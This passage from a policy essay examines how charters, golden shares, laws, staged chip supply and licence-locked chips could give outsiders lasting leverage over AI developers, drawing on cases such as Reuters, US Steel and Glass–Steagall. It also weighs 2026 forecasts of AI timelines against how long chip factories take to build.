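A company's charter can require an outsider's approval for certain changes. The outsider enforces this right in court, and the protection fails if the outsider approves changes too readily or can't afford to sue.

When the news agency Reuters listed its shares in 1984, it gave a single Founders Share to a company run by trustees, who were to protect its editorial independence. They could order any shareholder with more than 15 per cent to sell the excess, according to The New York Sun's *Thomson Wins Approval for $17.6B Takeover of Reuters*. In 2007 the trustees nevertheless backed a merger that gave Canada's Thomson family 53 per cent of the merged company. Unions said this betrayed the principle that no single interest should control Reuters, according to Press Gazette's *Reuters accused of betraying principles* (2007).

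The family agreed to adopt the trustees' principles, and the Founders Share survived the merger. In an interview with The Baron (2013), a website for former Reuters staff, the trustees' chairman said he would recommend using the share to stop a sale of the editorial business. The share lasted for decades, but the trustees gave up its most important limit when they came to favour a takeover.

Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, negotiated protections for its social mission, including an independent board, when Unilever bought it in 2000. It sued Unilever in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had interfered with its political statements and pushed out its chief executive. The brand now belongs to Magnum, which Unilever spun off. In July 2026 Magnum stopped funding the brand's charitable foundation, which said it would close at the end of the year (Alfred, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says it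 will shut down amid legal dispute*, 2026). Unilever had earlier audited the foundation and said it found conflicts of interest and poor financial control.

In August a federal judge dismissed most of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever but let claims about payments and governance continue (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*). Whoever is right, the case shows how vulnerable a company's mission is when its owner controls the money. A body that oversees an AI developer would be safer with its own income and a clear right to sue.

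A golden share gives a government special rights over a company, usually including a veto. In 2025, the US government demanded one in US Steel as a condition of approving the company's takeover by Japan's Nippon Steel. The share normally lets the president stop US Steel from moving jobs overseas, closing plants or going back on planned investments.

About three months later, US Steel said it would stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, which had nearly 800 workers. The takeover agreement required the plant to operate until 2027, according to CBT News. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly told the company's chief executive that Trump would use the golden share, and the company dropped the plan. Transport Topics (2025) quotes the White House as crediting "the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority".

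A golden share over an AI firm could similarly let a government stop a release, and the government would keep that power after the firm no longer needed its approval for anything else. But how the government used it would depend heavily on who was in office. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) quotes the law professor Alvin Velazquez calling the US Steel share a "wild card" under a president who isn't reliably pro-union. The share also leaves US Steel free to move jobs to non-union plants, which was one of the union's main fears.

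A government can easily give up such a share. When Britain privatised the carmaker Jaguar in 1984, it kept one to stop anyone from buying more than 15 per cent of the company before the end of 1990. In October 1989 it waived the limit, and Ford bought Jaguar.

### Laws

A legislature doesn't need the developer's consent to pass a law, so it can impose far greater burdens on the developer than any supplier could. Regulators and courts enforce the law. It fails if a later legislature repeals it or if regulators stop applying it strictly.

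In 1933, after thousands of American banks had failed, Congress passed the Glass–Steagall rules, which largely separated ordinary banks from firms that sold and traded shares. The rules stayed in place after the banks recovered. Regulators began to loosen them in the 1980s, and in 1998 the bank Citicorp merged with Travelers, a financial group that owned an investment bank, expecting Congress to change the law. Congress repealed the main restrictions in 1999. Public anger at the banks had produced rules that lasted 66 years, much longer than universal suffrage lasted in France after 1848.

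The post-1688 English settlement that North and Weingast describe had a further advantage, because the king still needed Parliament's money. An AI law could also rely on a continuing need, for example by making access to a large market conditional on yearly inspections.

### Supplies in stages and limits inside chips

Suppliers can also try to prolong a developer's dependence. A chipmaker or cloud company could deliver machines in small batches and stop if the developer broke its promises. This lets the supplier enforce the deal itself, but only until the developer finds another source.

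The United States tried something similar with nuclear fuel. In 1963 it agreed to supply uranium for India's Tarapur power station for 30 years, and India accepted international inspections there. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress made nuclear exports conditional on inspections at all of a country's nuclear sites. India refused, and France took over the fuel supply in the early 1980s with American agreement. The inspections at Tarapur continued. The United States kept the concession it had won at the start but could not use later deliveries to win a bigger one.

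AI hardware suits staged delivery quite well because frontier developers keep needing new chips. But a supplier that had borrowed to build might give in before the developer did.

Chips with built-in technical limits could enforce part of the deal. A chip might need a new digital licence every few months, or permission to join a very large cluster. Whoever controlled the digital keys used to grant these approvals would keep their leverage as long as the developer used those chips. This would also concentrate power in the key holder, and a government could order that company to switch off a developer's chips for political reasons.

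In February 2021 Nvidia released a graphics card designed to run at half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that more cards would go to gamers. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally published software that removed the limit. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash found a way to unlock most of the restricted cards. A limit designed for AI chips would probably have much stronger security, but an AI developer with its own data centre could work on breaking it in secret, and could also keep using older chips that had no such limit.

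### How much time is left

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

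Its main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with AI responsible for most of the increase. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model put the chance of such a large effect from AI by November below 4 per cent. The forecast could therefore change quickly again. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, somewhat overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate they revised to about 75 per cent in July.

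A larger panel expected to wait much longer. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it by 2050. The experts' middle range was 2039 to 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting competitions, was 2047.

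The panel answered in April and May, six months before METR's estimate, and has been too cautious about the near term. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. One of Anthropic's models had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. This makes the AI Futures Project's dates more plausible than they would have seemed in the spring, though fast progress in software may not extend to every office job.

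Factories take longer to build than the time allowed in the shorter forecast. TSMC took about four and a half years from announcing its first Arizona plant to reaching volume production, so a similar plant announced in December 2026 would be ready around mid-2031. Construction of two nuclear reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia began in 2013, and they opened in 2023 and 2024. Solar farms and batteries can be much quicker to build, so electricity may be easier to replace than chips.

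If the AI Futures Project is right, developers will still depend on today's chip factories when the most important decisions are made. Outsiders would have leverage but very little time to use it. Delaware's review of OpenAI's restructuring took about a year, and a similar negotiation begun now might end after a superhuman AI researcher already exists. But a short deal would be worth much more, because a binding three-year deal signed in December 2026 would last until the end of 2029 and cover the whole period that the group worries about most.

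If the panel's medians are more accurate, the same deal would expire about 20 years too early. By then developers could have paid for new factories and found other suppliers. But legislatures would have time to pass laws, and outsiders might get several more chances to bargain during slumps or shortages. A concession that slowed development would also leave more time to negotiate a more durable one.

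### If AI changes who needs whom

AI could itself help developers replace their suppliers, although this is largely conjecture. The first benefits would probably come in software. AI that writes code well could make it cheaper to adapt programs built on Nvidia's software to other chips. AI can also get more out of existing machines. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AI agent AlphaEvolve had found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity.

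That is a useful saving for a company of Google's size, but it doesn't replace a chip foundry. AI might help engineers design lithography machines or find faults in a new factory sooner, but someone would still have to make the mirrors, install the equipment and run thousands of test wafers. So dependence on TSMC and ASML will probably outlast dependence on Nvidia's software, unless robots become good enough to speed up construction too.

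Suppliers and governments may also come to need AI too much to risk a dispute. It is too early to know how far this will go, but Europe's dependence on Russian gas suggests how it might happen. Germany bought more than half of its gas from Russia in 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union banned Russian coal and most seaborne oil but kept buying gas, which was harder to replace. It did not agree to phase out Russian gas completely until December 2025.

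A government that ran its tax office and air defences on AI might hesitate in the same way. A chipmaker could face a similar problem if its engineers relied on Claude to design its next chip, since Anthropic could answer a threat to withhold chips by threatening to withhold Claude.

Competition between developers makes this less of a worry, because a customer that can switch can still refuse one developer. The Pentagon, for example, moved most of its AI work to other models within months of falling out with Anthropic. But a customer would find it much harder to support a measure that cut off all developers at once, even though treating every developer alike would be fairest.

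Outsiders could avoid much of that harm by threatening to delay only new models. A hospital that relies on last year's system loses little if a regulator delays this year's. Similarly, Anthropic's customers could keep using its older models during the June shutdown. Governments may therefore remain willing to delay new models long after they become unwilling to switch off the ones they use.
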